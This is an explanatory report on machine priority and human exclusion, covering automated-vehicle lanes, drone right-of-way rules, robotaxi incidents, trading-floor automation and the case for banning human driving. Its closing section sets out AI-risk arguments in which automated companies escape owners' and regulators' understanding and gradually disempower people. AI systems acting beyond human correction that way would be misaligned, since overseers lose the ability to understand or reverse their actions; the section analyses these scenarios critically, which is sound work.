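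*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two remedies researchers have proposed for unequal agents: giving everyone a basic agent, and certifying agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. A basic agent would help most with avoidable fees and bad contracts. Certification would address the price gap in Anthropic's experiment, where people couldn't tell from their own deals that they had the weaker model. But it would stop someone with a basic agent from buying from a seller with a better one, even when the deal would benefit both.

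## Do lanes, signals and right-of-way rules give machines priority?

Few traffic rules put automated vehicles ahead of people today, but researchers and regulators have proposed several that would. These include lanes and districts closed to human drivers, junctions that automated cars could cross on a red light, and an American rule that would make some pilots give way to drones. Reserving a lane can make traffic worse until many vehicles can use it. In a simple two-lane example, strictly separating automated and human-driven cars works better than mixing them only when automated cars make up 59 to 73% of traffic.

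Road users' behaviour can give priority to someone who doesn't have it under the written rules. A pedestrian may have no right to cross in the middle of a street, but can still go first by stepping in front of a car that always stops.

### One reserved lane out of two

Suppose a lane of human drivers carries 2,000 cars an hour and a lane of platoons carries 4,000. If everyone uses both lanes in random order and a share p of the cars is automated, the capacity formula from the second section gives the road a total of

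8,000 / (2 − p²) cars an hour.

Now suppose the road authority reserves one lane for automated cars and the other for people. The first lane to fill limits the traffic, so the road carries

2,000 / (1 − p) or 4,000 / p cars an hour, whichever is smaller.

With separate lanes, the human lane fills first until automated cars reach two-thirds of the traffic. Separation is better than mixing when the automated share, p, is between 2 − √2 (about 59%) and 73%. Above 73%, mixing is better again because the automated lane is full while the human lane has spare room.

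A third arrangement is to put automated cars in one lane as far as they fit, but let people use both.

| Automated share | Everyone mixes | Strict separation | Automated cars grouped, people in both lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,080 | 2,500 | 4,160 |
| 40% | 4,350 | 3,330 | 4,650 |
| 50% | 4,570 | 4,000 | 5,050 |
| 67% | 5,140 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 80% | 5,880 | 5,000 | 6,210 |

The third arrangement does at least as well as the others at every share, so in this calculation the extra capacity comes from grouping the automated cars, not from keeping human drivers out. Xiao, Wang and van Arem (2020), in *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane*, cite a mathematical study that reached a similar conclusion. They doubt this arrangement would work as well in practice, because human drivers who enter the lane can easily split up a platoon.

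Strict separation also changes who waits. If 3,600 cars arrive in an hour and 20% are automated, two mixed lanes can carry them all. If one lane is reserved for automated cars, those 720 cars move freely, but the other 2,880 must use a lane that carries only 2,000 an hour. After an hour, 880 cars are queuing, and the last driver will wait about 26 minutes.

A reserved lane takes a smaller part of a wider road away from people. When one lane of four is reserved, the same calculation gives a break-even share of about 28%.

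### What happened on a simulated Californian motorway

Xiao and colleagues tested a reserved lane in a model of State Route 99 near Sacramento, a 20-kilometre stretch with 16 on-ramps and 12 off-ramps. The real road has a carpool lane during the morning rush. They gave that lane to cars with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which could also use the other lanes, and compared the results with the original road, with its carpool lane and no CACC cars.

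| Share of cars with CACC | Total travel time | Average delay per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +42% | +110% |
| 20% | +31% | +75% |
| 40% | −31% | −71% |
| 50% | −36% | −77% |

At 30%, congestion was about the same as on the original road. This was roughly as expected, since carpools had made up about 29% of traffic when the morning jam formed. At 10%, the reserved lane was open to only a third as many vehicles, and everyone else had to squeeze into the remaining lanes. At these low shares, CACC cars had shorter and more predictable delays than human-driven cars, so the lane benefited their owners while making traffic worse overall.

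The gain at 40% is weaker evidence for reserved lanes than the loss at 10% is against them. At 40%, many more cars could follow one another closely, which would have helped traffic somewhat even without a reserved lane.

The lane also created a hazard. At low shares, Xiao and colleagues found places where traffic in the reserved lane moved up to 100 km/h faster than traffic beside it. A car leaving the reserved lane for an exit must brake hard or force its way into a queue. At higher shares the speeds were closer, partly because cars entering and leaving the reserved lane slowed its traffic well before it was full.

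Lanes reserved for automated vehicles are rare on real roads. In March 2025 Japan began a trial that gives automated trucks a priority lane on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway on weekday nights. Few people drive at that time, so the trial avoids most of the conflict seen in the simulations.

### A lane for cars that obey

A road authority might also favour automated cars because they follow complicated rules more reliably than people do. Kraicer, Haddad and colleagues propose separate laws for automated and human-driven cars in *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow of Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025). The automated cars they consider drive no better than a competent person, so any benefit comes from the laws.

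In one simulation, a two-lane road narrows to one lane. For the last 500 metres before the merge, only buses and automated cars with enough people inside may use the left lane. Every minute, a computer checks the speed in that lane and raises the number of occupants a car needs if traffic is slow, or lowers it if traffic is fast.

Human-driven cars can't use the lane however many people they carry, while an automated car with one occupant may be allowed in. Kraicer and colleagues justify this by arguing that occupancy rules are hard to enforce, because drivers often break them and cameras can't reliably count the people in a car.

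They measured delay per person, so a bus with seven passengers counts seven times as much as a car with one occupant. These are the results in seconds for the lightest of their three daily traffic patterns.

| Who may use the left lane | 10% automated | 30% automated | 50% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses only | 622 | 622 | 622 |
| Buses and all automated cars | 64 | 418 | 1,139 |
| Buses and automated cars with enough occupants (one version of the changing limit) | 73 | 204 | 266 |

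When every vehicle could use both lanes, the delay was 1,284 seconds because too many cars had to merge at the end. Traffic flowed best when about a fifth of vehicles used the left lane. Automated cars are a convenient way to select that fifth, but any other group of the same size would have worked about as well in the simulation. When the left lane was open to all cars with at least three occupants, whether automated or driven by people, the delay was 75 seconds. The researchers rejected that option only because police could not enforce it.

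Human drivers sometimes gained from the rule that excluded them. In the lightest traffic, with 10% of vehicles automated, the time people lost on the road fell from 143 seconds to 58, compared with a bus-only lane. In heavier traffic with 30% automated, it rose from 193 seconds to 204, while automated cars with five occupants lost only 102. (These figures leave out the time spent waiting to get onto the road.)

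The benefits were smaller in a more realistic model of a motorway in Tel Aviv, where five lanes narrow to three. With 10% of vehicles automated, the changing limit cut the average delay from 1,153 seconds to 1,027. When Kraicer and colleagues added a nearby junction, the best policy was to have no restricted lane.

### Roads without lanes and districts without drivers

Some designs for automated traffic give a road authority a much stronger reason to exclude people. Cars and trucks fill only about half the width of their lanes. In lane-free traffic, automated cars coordinating by radio could spread across the whole road and pass one another wherever there was room. A faster car could "nudge" a slower one ahead by sending it a radio message to move sideways, but a human driver's car wouldn't receive the message.

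Syed, Rostami-Shahrbabaki and Bogenberger (2025), in *Can Human Drivers and Connected Autonomous Vehicles Co-exist in Lane-Free Traffic?*, simulated human drivers and automated cars sharing a one-kilometre ring road without lanes. When 5% of the drivers were human, the road's capacity fell by 20%. With 40% it fell by nearly half, and with only human drivers by nearly 60%. When the automated cars were programmed to form corridors around the human drivers, flow improved by nearly 10% at best. The researchers conclude that about 60% of vehicles would have to be automated before the main benefits appeared.

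The simulated people followed a model of traffic in countries where drivers pay little attention to lanes. Nobody has data on how people would drive among coordinated cars on a road without lanes, so the 20% figure is uncertain. It still shows that human drivers affect this design differently from an ordinary platoon lane. In the capacity formula for platoons, a few human drivers reduce the gain because they keep longer gaps. On the road without lanes, each human driver also disturbs the automated cars nearby, and Syed and colleagues think an automated car that lost its radio connection could do the same.

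A city could also close whole districts to human drivers. Fan, van Essen and Correia modelled this for the Dutch city of Delft in *A bi-level framework for heterogeneous fleet sizing of ride-hailing services* (2024). In their model, a taxi company ran both automated and ordinary taxis and sent them along the routes that suited it best, while private motorists chose their own. A small automated-only zone forced human drivers to detour. As the zone grew, congestion fell and more people travelled by automated taxi.

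People who still drive may be worse off even though congestion falls. If the zone is a square, a driver who used to go straight through the middle must now travel an extra distance equal to its width, so a zone 3 kilometres wide adds 3 kilometres to the trip. A larger zone can therefore shorten the average trip mainly by persuading people to stop driving. Fan and colleagues' model also has no privately owned automated cars, so a resident who wants to travel by car inside the zone has to use the taxi company.

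### Junctions that take bookings

Traffic lights make cars wait even when nobody is crossing. If a light is red for 34 seconds in every 60, a car that arrives at a random moment on an almost empty road waits 34² / (2 × 60) = 9.6 seconds on average.

In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008), Dresner and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas, proposed replacing traffic lights with a booking system. An approaching car sends the junction's computer a request with its expected arrival time, speed and intended turn. The computer divides the junction into small squares and calculates which of them the car would occupy at each moment. It accepts the request if no other car has booked any of those squares for the same time. Otherwise, the car slows down and sends another request. In light traffic, few cars would have to stop.

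People can't time their arrival precisely enough to keep such a booking, so Dresner and Stone designed a second version with ordinary lights for human drivers. The computer keeps clear every path that a driver with a green light might take, but automated cars can still book a crossing on a red light. The signal rules therefore give automated cars priority, because an automated car may go when a human driver in the same position has to wait.

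The privilege is worth little when many drivers are human, because an automated car can't use it if a person is waiting in front. In a long queue on a single-lane road, the average number of automated cars ahead of the first human driver is

p / (1 − p),

where p is again the automated share. That is one car at 50%, four at 80% and nine at 90%. Later research by Stone's group found that the version with lights had little advantage over ordinary signals until about 90% of vehicles were automated. A city could give automated cars their own lane at the junction to obtain the benefit sooner, but people would then have less room to queue.

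Hajbabaie and colleagues at North Carolina State University propose adding a white light to traffic signals. When enough automated cars are approaching, they coordinate the order of crossing and the signal turns white. The white light means that human drivers should follow the car ahead, going if it goes and stopping if it stops. In the team's simulations, delays fell by 3% when 10% of vehicles were automated and by 10.7% when 30% were.

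Unlike the booking system, the white light lets people without a radio share the benefit of coordination. But a driver who obeys it enters the junction without judging whether the way is clear. The automated car in front must reserve enough time for everyone behind it, including a person who takes a second or more to react. If it reserved only enough for itself, the next driver could follow it into the path of crossing traffic.

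### Drones and aircraft that do not broadcast

A proposed American rule would put some machines ahead of people by default. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, published it in August 2025 for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, mostly at low altitude. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the right-of-way rule. A drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless the aircraft was

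- broadcasting its position,
- flying in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports,
- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- flying over an area in the FAA's highest category of population density.

A pilot could keep priority in most places by carrying a transmitter. The FAA would accept the standard one, ADS-B Out, or an approved alternative. The pilot's priority there would therefore depend on sharing information with the machines.

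The rule makes practical sense because a drone can't give way to an aircraft it hasn't detected. The FAA would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B or C airspace and over the most populated areas, so elsewhere a drone might miss them.

But the pilot may be unable to detect the drone either. In comments to the FAA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) cites a 2017 study of how well pilots can spot small drones near airports. The estimated chance of spotting one was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those hobbyists fly. An aircraft at 100 knots covers about 51 metres a second, so a pilot who first notices a drone 300 metres ahead has about six seconds to recognise it and turn away. If neither side detects the other, right-of-way rules can only be used to assign fault after a collision.

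AOPA objects mainly because existing rules give priority to the less manoeuvrable aircraft, and many drones can stop and hover, unlike aeroplanes. The association also considers it wrong for a drone with nobody on board to have priority over an aircraft carrying people. AOPA would make an exception for drones that hover close to the ground or a structure to inspect it. According to AOPA, the proposal goes further in "shielded areas" close to structures such as power lines, where drones would have complete priority even over a pilot with a transmitter.

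The dispute is also about who should pay. AOPA argues that drones, as the newcomers, should carry equipment that detects every aircraft. It adds that transmitters sometimes fail, and that hills and buildings can block their signals at low altitude, where crop sprayers, seaplanes and emergency crews often fly. AOPA has an interest in this answer because it represents aircraft owners, who would have to buy the transmitters. But the evidence that pilots rarely see small drones is a serious problem for the proposal regardless of who pays.

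The FAA said that more than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed the right-of-way rule. Many commenters warned that changing priority from one area to another would be confusing. Some wanted every crewed aircraft at low altitude to carry a transmitter. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet (about 150 metres) but was concerned about the cost. Cheaper portable devices might resolve much of the dispute. AOPA supports developing them but does not support using them to decide who has priority.

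The FAA asked for more comments on these points in January 2026. The final rule entered White House review on 10 July and was still under review on 3 December, with a legal deadline of 7 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA could still change the right-of-way provisions in the final version.

### When a machine always gives way

On city streets, a cautious machine can lose priority that the law gives it. Imagine a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a car. Stepping out saves a short wait if the car stops and causes a serious injury if it doesn't. Stepping out is worthwhile only if

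chance the car fails to stop × harm of being hit < chance it stops × value of the time saved.

If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian should step out only when the chance that the car fails to stop is below about one in a million. It would then be sensible to wait for human drivers if they failed to stop once in a thousand times, but to step out every time in front of an automated car that failed once in ten million.

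In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to analyse how pedestrians and automated cars interact. He concluded that because the cars would be cautious, pedestrians could cross in front of them with impunity, which might make city centres better for walking. That caution would also slow the cars down, so fewer people might want to buy or ride in one.

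If cars always waited for pedestrians, traffic on a busy street could slow considerably. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random and each takes five seconds to cross. With 100 pedestrians an hour, the crossing is empty 87% of the time. With 500 it is empty half the time, and with 1,500 only 12% of the time. Many of these gaps would also be too short for a car to get through.

People take advantage of cautious vehicles, though the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters found they could immobilise a driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The following year, men stood in front of a Waymo car there and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car stayed still while they blocked its way, so she couldn't leave. These incidents show that people can obstruct a machine that always stops, but not how often pedestrians use its caution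 to cross sooner.

In the Dutch truck trial, cars often moved in ahead of the front truck, but that doesn't settle the question either, because they might have done the same to a slow human driver who left the same gap.

People who share a narrow road often take turns rather than exploit each other's caution, and each gives way partly because the other did last time. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested how driving aids affect this turn-taking in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. They had 300 people in 150 pairs drive small robotic vehicles over the internet, in a game where someone had to give way.

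Automatic braking made people more willing to let the other driver go first. Automatic steering, which avoided crashes for the drivers, stopped pairs of drivers from learning to take turns, and each person mostly pursued their own interest. The effect continued after the researchers switched the steering aid off. Letting the drivers send messages didn't help, because they rarely sent any when they had the aid.

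That experiment suggests that the type of help matters more than whether a machine is involved. People with automatic braking still had to decide who should go first, while people with automatic steering could skip that decision and still avoid a crash. Both drivers were human, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a fully automated car.

### More assertive robotaxis and California's freeway ban

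Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, made its cars more assertive because, it said, overly passive cars disrupted traffic. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had begun to drive more like human taxi drivers.

Assertive driving can help at a junction where everybody is hesitating, because a car that edges forward shows that it is about to go. It works less well against someone determined to take advantage. A pedestrian who knows that the car will still brake in an emergency can step out anyway, and removing that advantage completely would mean programming the car to hit people rather than brake.

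An automated car can also fail to give way when it should. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles considered both incidents when it banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November.

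In both places, temporary instructions took priority over the normal traffic rules. A closed lane is reserved for the workers in it, and drivers must stay behind a patrol car that is holding traffic back. The DMV was mainly concerned that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones even after earlier restrictions and attempted fixes. It did not attribute this to more assertive driving. A car that fails to recognise a closure will enter it even if it normally drives cautiously, and other cars with the same software may well make the same mistake.

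Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 construction site had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Paoletto, but the DMV acted on the risk to people in future closures. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere while it reviewed the cars' performance. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

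## Are people being pushed out?

Automation has removed most of the people who traded shares by hand on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, but the investors they served are still in the market. Some philosophers want governments to ban human driving once driverless cars are safer. American lawmakers spent much of 2026 on nearly the opposite question, whether a driverless vehicle should have to carry a person. Some AI researchers fear that people could gradually lose influence over the whole economy. Evidence from roads and markets supports parts of their argument but can't test its most important step.

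### Three ways out

People may leave a shared system because the drawbacks of staying outweigh the benefits. If a fleet operator jammed roads to win customers, people could still drive independently, but fewer would want to. Redesigning the system around machines can also shut people out, as when a website sets a puzzle that a visitor's browser can't run. Or a rule can bar them, such as one that reserves a lane for automated cars.

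When a government bars people from something, they know who to blame and can vote or sue. Being pushed out by rising costs or redesigns is harder to contest because there may never be a single decision to oppose.

When people stop using a shared system in one way, they can also make it easier to exclude those who remain. Suppose a town spends £5,000 a year on traffic lights at a junction that automated cars could cross without them. With 10,000 human drivers, the lights cost 50p per driver. If all but 100 switch to automated cars, the cost rises to £50 per driver, and the town has a good reason to remove the lights. A ban on human drivers at that junction would then affect almost nobody, even though most of the 10,000 didn't mean to give up the lights when they changed cars.

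### Who left the trading floor

About 3,000 people worked on the NYSE floor around 2000 and about 1,500 in May 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010). Three years later there were 700 traders, in three rooms instead of five, as Fortune's *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader* (2013) reports. (The last figure may leave out support staff.)

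Many of the people who left the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor had never traded. At its height the floor had about 5,000 workers, but only 1,366 were members with a licence to trade, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *Why the NYSE Trading Floor Is a Lot Quieter These Days*. The rest were support staff, and the exchange needed fewer of them once electronic orders replaced paper. The number of members later fell to 300.

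Human market makers also came to handle a smaller share of trades. On the NYSE they were called specialists, and each was responsible for orderly trading in particular stocks. Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800* reports that specialists' involvement fell from one trade in seven to one in 30 within five years. In 2004, 80% of trading in the exchange's listed stocks took place on the floor, but that figure later dropped below half.

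The exchange redesigned its own trading around electronic orders and customers took their business elsewhere, but no rule forced these people out. The Los Angeles Times reports that the NYSE's share of all American trades fell from more than three-quarters to a third in four years, as all-electronic rivals grew.

Investors stayed, and most now trade through their brokers' software. In the United States, brokers send most small investors' orders to large trading firms called wholesalers instead of to an exchange. The wholesaler usually fills the order at a slightly better price than the best one on the exchanges. It can do this because small investors rarely know something other traders don't. This arrangement keeps small investors out of the speed races, but it leaves the exchanges with a higher proportion of orders from well-informed traders, which can widen the spread there.

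Someone saving for retirement can now buy shares more cheaply than when traders crowded the exchange floor. But people have mostly lost the chance to earn a living as middlemen between buyers and sellers.

### What the remaining floor traders contribute

The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19 and began to reopen it on 26 May. Floor brokers had been handling about a third of the exchange's orders, according to Markets Media's *Trading Loses Color*.

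Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to test what these people added. They measured how trading changed in the affected shares and subtracted the change in comparable unaffected shares, which removes any effect of the pandemic common to both groups. Without the floor, spreads were wider and prices less accurate. Pricing errors rose by 2 to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023). Roesch suggests that people on the floor pass on information that electronic systems don't, and that clients get better results when they let a broker use some judgement.

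The NYSE lets floor brokers enter orders for the closing auction later than other traders can. *Vestigial Tails?* (2021) reports that last-minute price changes were more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, which has no such rule. A reversal suggests that the closing price was wrong, and evidence from the 2020 floor closure supports the view that the late orders were the cause. The rule gives people an advantage over machines, and it seems to cost other investors money.

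Both results can be right, because one concerns closing auctions and the other trading more generally. Neither suggests that the market needs many floor traders. The exchange lost little market share while the floor was shut, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, so customers evidently didn't value the floor enough to leave when it closed.

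### The argument for outlawing human driving

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University, make the best-known case for banning human driving. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), they argue that selling driverless cars is wrong while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars endanger other people less, they argue, a sober human driver would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because driving would expose others to an easily avoidable risk. Society already bans drunk driving for that reason.

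Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, also compare human driving to drunk driving, and add that the usual reasons for compulsory vaccination would support compulsory automation. They would ban the production and sale of new human-driven cars. Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016) gives the example of turn signals, which few cars had before the 1940s but nobody would now let a manufacturer leave out.

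Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to bring a ban closer. Someone hurt by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent not to use the car's automated mode, or that the manufacturer was wrong to offer manual control. Cost could also push human drivers out before any ban. Driverless cars should be cheaper to insure, and a car without a steering wheel should be cheaper to build.

Cheaper insurance for driverless cars would not by itself raise premiums for human drivers. If human drivers pay £600 a year and driverless cars later cost £150 to insure, driving yourself becomes more expensive by comparison, but human drivers still pay £600. Their premiums would rise if the safest drivers switched first, because those who remained would be riskier to insure. Premiums could also fall, because the cars around human drivers would be less likely to cause a crash.

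Opponents who argue from liberty accept that the state may stop people from endangering others, but deny that every avoidable risk violates someone's rights. A Sunday drive for pleasure exposes other people to a risk they gain nothing from, but hardly anyone would ban it. On this view, a ban on human driving is justified only if the extra risk is large. Speed limiters raise a similar difficulty, since they would save many lives but the public has never demanded them. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter takes something from drivers while automation frees them from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for those who refuse automation. Their reply is a prediction about public opinion and doesn't explain why one avoidable risk is acceptable and the other isn't.

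A ban also might not be the only way to remove the danger. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, expects collision-avoidance systems in human-driven cars to approach the safety of full automation. If they do, human driving would add little risk. The institute nevertheless imagines cities charging tolls on human-driven cars in congested areas, then gradually reserving roads for automated ones. Such tolls would be hardest on people who can't afford a newer car. But automation would give mobility to people whose disabilities prevent them from driving, and human driving puts pedestrians at risk without their consent.

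Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, support banning manual driving in regular traffic if automated cars become significantly safer. They expect resistance from people who love driving and propose a way to reconcile the ban with that love. Such a ban could, for example, still allow manual driving on closed tracks.

Even supporters expect a long transition. Sparrow and Howard note that the average American car was over 11 years old, and doubt that any government could win support for banning the cars people already own. They think a rule applying only to new cars is more likely. If owners replaced one car in twenty each year, half the cars on the road would still need a human driver ten years after such a rule began.

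### Does the safety premise hold?

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It puts the reduction at 95% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

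| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The figures for pedestrians and cyclists matter most to Sparrow and Howard's argument, because it concerns risk to others.

The rear-end figures help to show whether people run into automated cars unusually often. An ordinary rear-end crash involves one vehicle in front and one behind, so about 85 of the 169 vehicles in the human benchmark would have been hit from behind. Even if other drivers ran into Waymo's cars in all 88 of its rear-end crashes, that would be only about as often as they run into any other car.

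Waymo made the comparison itself. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also raises the figure for human drivers to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 75% instead of 82%.

An independent study found a similar benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo published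 its mileage.

Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, which makes the average easier to beat. But if the worst drivers did 10% of the driving and had half the injury crashes, the others would still have about 2.1 injury crashes per million miles, three times Waymo's rate. To match Waymo, a driver would have to be more than five times as safe as the average.

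The same data allow a rough estimate of the avoidable risk. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year at the average human crash rate has about a 3.8% chance each year of being in an injury crash, compared with 0.7% for a Waymo car covering the same distance. The gap of 3.1 percentage points is an upper limit on the extra risk to others, because the driver might be the one hurt or might not be at fault. Across a million drivers, it comes to about 31,000 extra injury-crash involvements a year, though opponents of a ban could call the risk per driver small.

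The safety premise is therefore well supported for one company's cars on city streets in mild climates. It isn't established for freeways, where California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November, or for cars that people can buy. In September 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles, or one for every 75,000 registered in the United States. Banning human driving then would have left most people with no car to use.

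### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

The main American proposals would have protected paid drivers or made driverless cars easier to sell. None of the proposals described below would stop people from driving.

In Minneapolis, four councillors proposed that every driverless car carry a licensed "safety monitor" with access to the controls, paid at least the minimum wage. They cited safety, traffic disruption and the jobs of thousands of gig workers, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*. Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban". The mayor vetoed the council's ordinance, and an attempt to override him failed 7–5, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. The override vote was on 15 October, and supporters said they would try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis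 City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

Colorado's legislature passed a similar rule for trucks, 59–4 and 27–8. It would have required someone with a commercial licence to monitor each automated truck from inside and take over if necessary. The governor vetoed it on 28 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026).

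These rules would save some jobs but might add little safety. Sparrow and Howard argue that people who supervise a highly reliable vehicle soon stop paying attention, though trained professionals do so less. They cite estimates that a supervisor needs at least 2 seconds, and sometimes more than 30, to understand what is happening on the road. At 90 km/h, a vehicle covers 50 metres in 2 seconds.

A Washington, D.C., bill revised in November would limit each operator to 200 automated vehicles and give ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively, according to *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that an Illinois bill for a pilot programme stalled while drivers warned of job losses. By May, labour groups had blocked proposals in at least eight states that would have helped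 driverless-car companies, according to *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

A federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, could override such state rules. A House panel advanced it in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The bill would let manufacturers sell cars without steering wheels but would not require anyone to buy one.

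As in finance, people who do the work for a living are most at risk. Robotaxis made up less than 1% of the American ride-hailing market in 2025, and Goldman Sachs projected about 8% by 2030, according to Rogelberg. If the projection is right and the market doesn't shrink, most drivers would still have work in 2030, though they might have fewer customers or lower fares.

### Could people lose influence over the whole economy?

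Some AI researchers argue that people could be pushed out of much more than driving and trading. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes one version, the "production web". In his story, companies adopt AI tools that help managers, then replace the managers. Automated companies increasingly supply one another, and companies that still rely on people can't keep up. Owners and regulators no longer understand what the automated companies are doing. Eventually these companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as clean water, though nobody wanted that result. Removing one company wouldn't help, because another would take its place.

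Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to culture and government as well as the economy. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Competition pushes companies and governments to use AI wherever it is cheaper or faster than people.
2. Institutions then need people less as workers, taxpayers and experts, so people lose bargaining power.
3. AI systems deal more with one another, and people find it harder to understand or correct the results.
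4. Organisations that keep people in charge fall behind, while the winners use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes the change hard to reverse.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages. It loses money when people are too ill or badly educated to work, so it has a financial reason to pay for hospitals and schools as well as a political one. If most of the revenue came from taxes on AI companies instead, the financial reason would weaken. People could still vote, but they would rely more on voting to keep these services funded.

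Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could end in an existential catastrophe, even without hostile AI or a sudden leap in its abilities. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) warn more narrowly that AI systems that each work as intended may still cause harm together by failing to coordinate, fighting or colluding. The learning vehicles that couldn't settle on routes, the races between trading firms and the pricing programs that kept prices high are small examples of these, in that order.

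One objection is that people can lose their jobs and still keep their influence if they own the automated companies and elect the governments that regulate them. That depends on whether ownership is widely shared and whether owners can tell what their systems are doing. Knight Capital owned and ran its faulty program, and its staff still couldn't stop it quickly.

Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Yet AI development needs electricity, computer chips and enforceable contracts. If institutions decayed badly enough, they might stop providing these, and progress could slow before people lost control.

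Finance is good evidence for the first step, because competition kept trading firms paying for speed even though they might all have been better off spending less. But this competition cost investors little, and it did not take control of the market away from people. Regulators could still impose price bands and force brokers to control their programs.

Evidence from roads and markets cannot test the second step, because the rest of the economy still needed people. A floor trader who lost his job could find other work, and governments still relied on the public he belonged to for taxes. The argument is about a time when most people have lost their economic role at once.

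The disputes over driverless vehicles could eventually provide a small test of whether workers lose political influence as machines replace them. Drivers and their unions blocked bills in at least eight states while robotaxis still had only a tiny share of the market. If robotaxis take most of it, there will be far fewer drivers to pay union dues, lobby lawmakers or threaten a strike.
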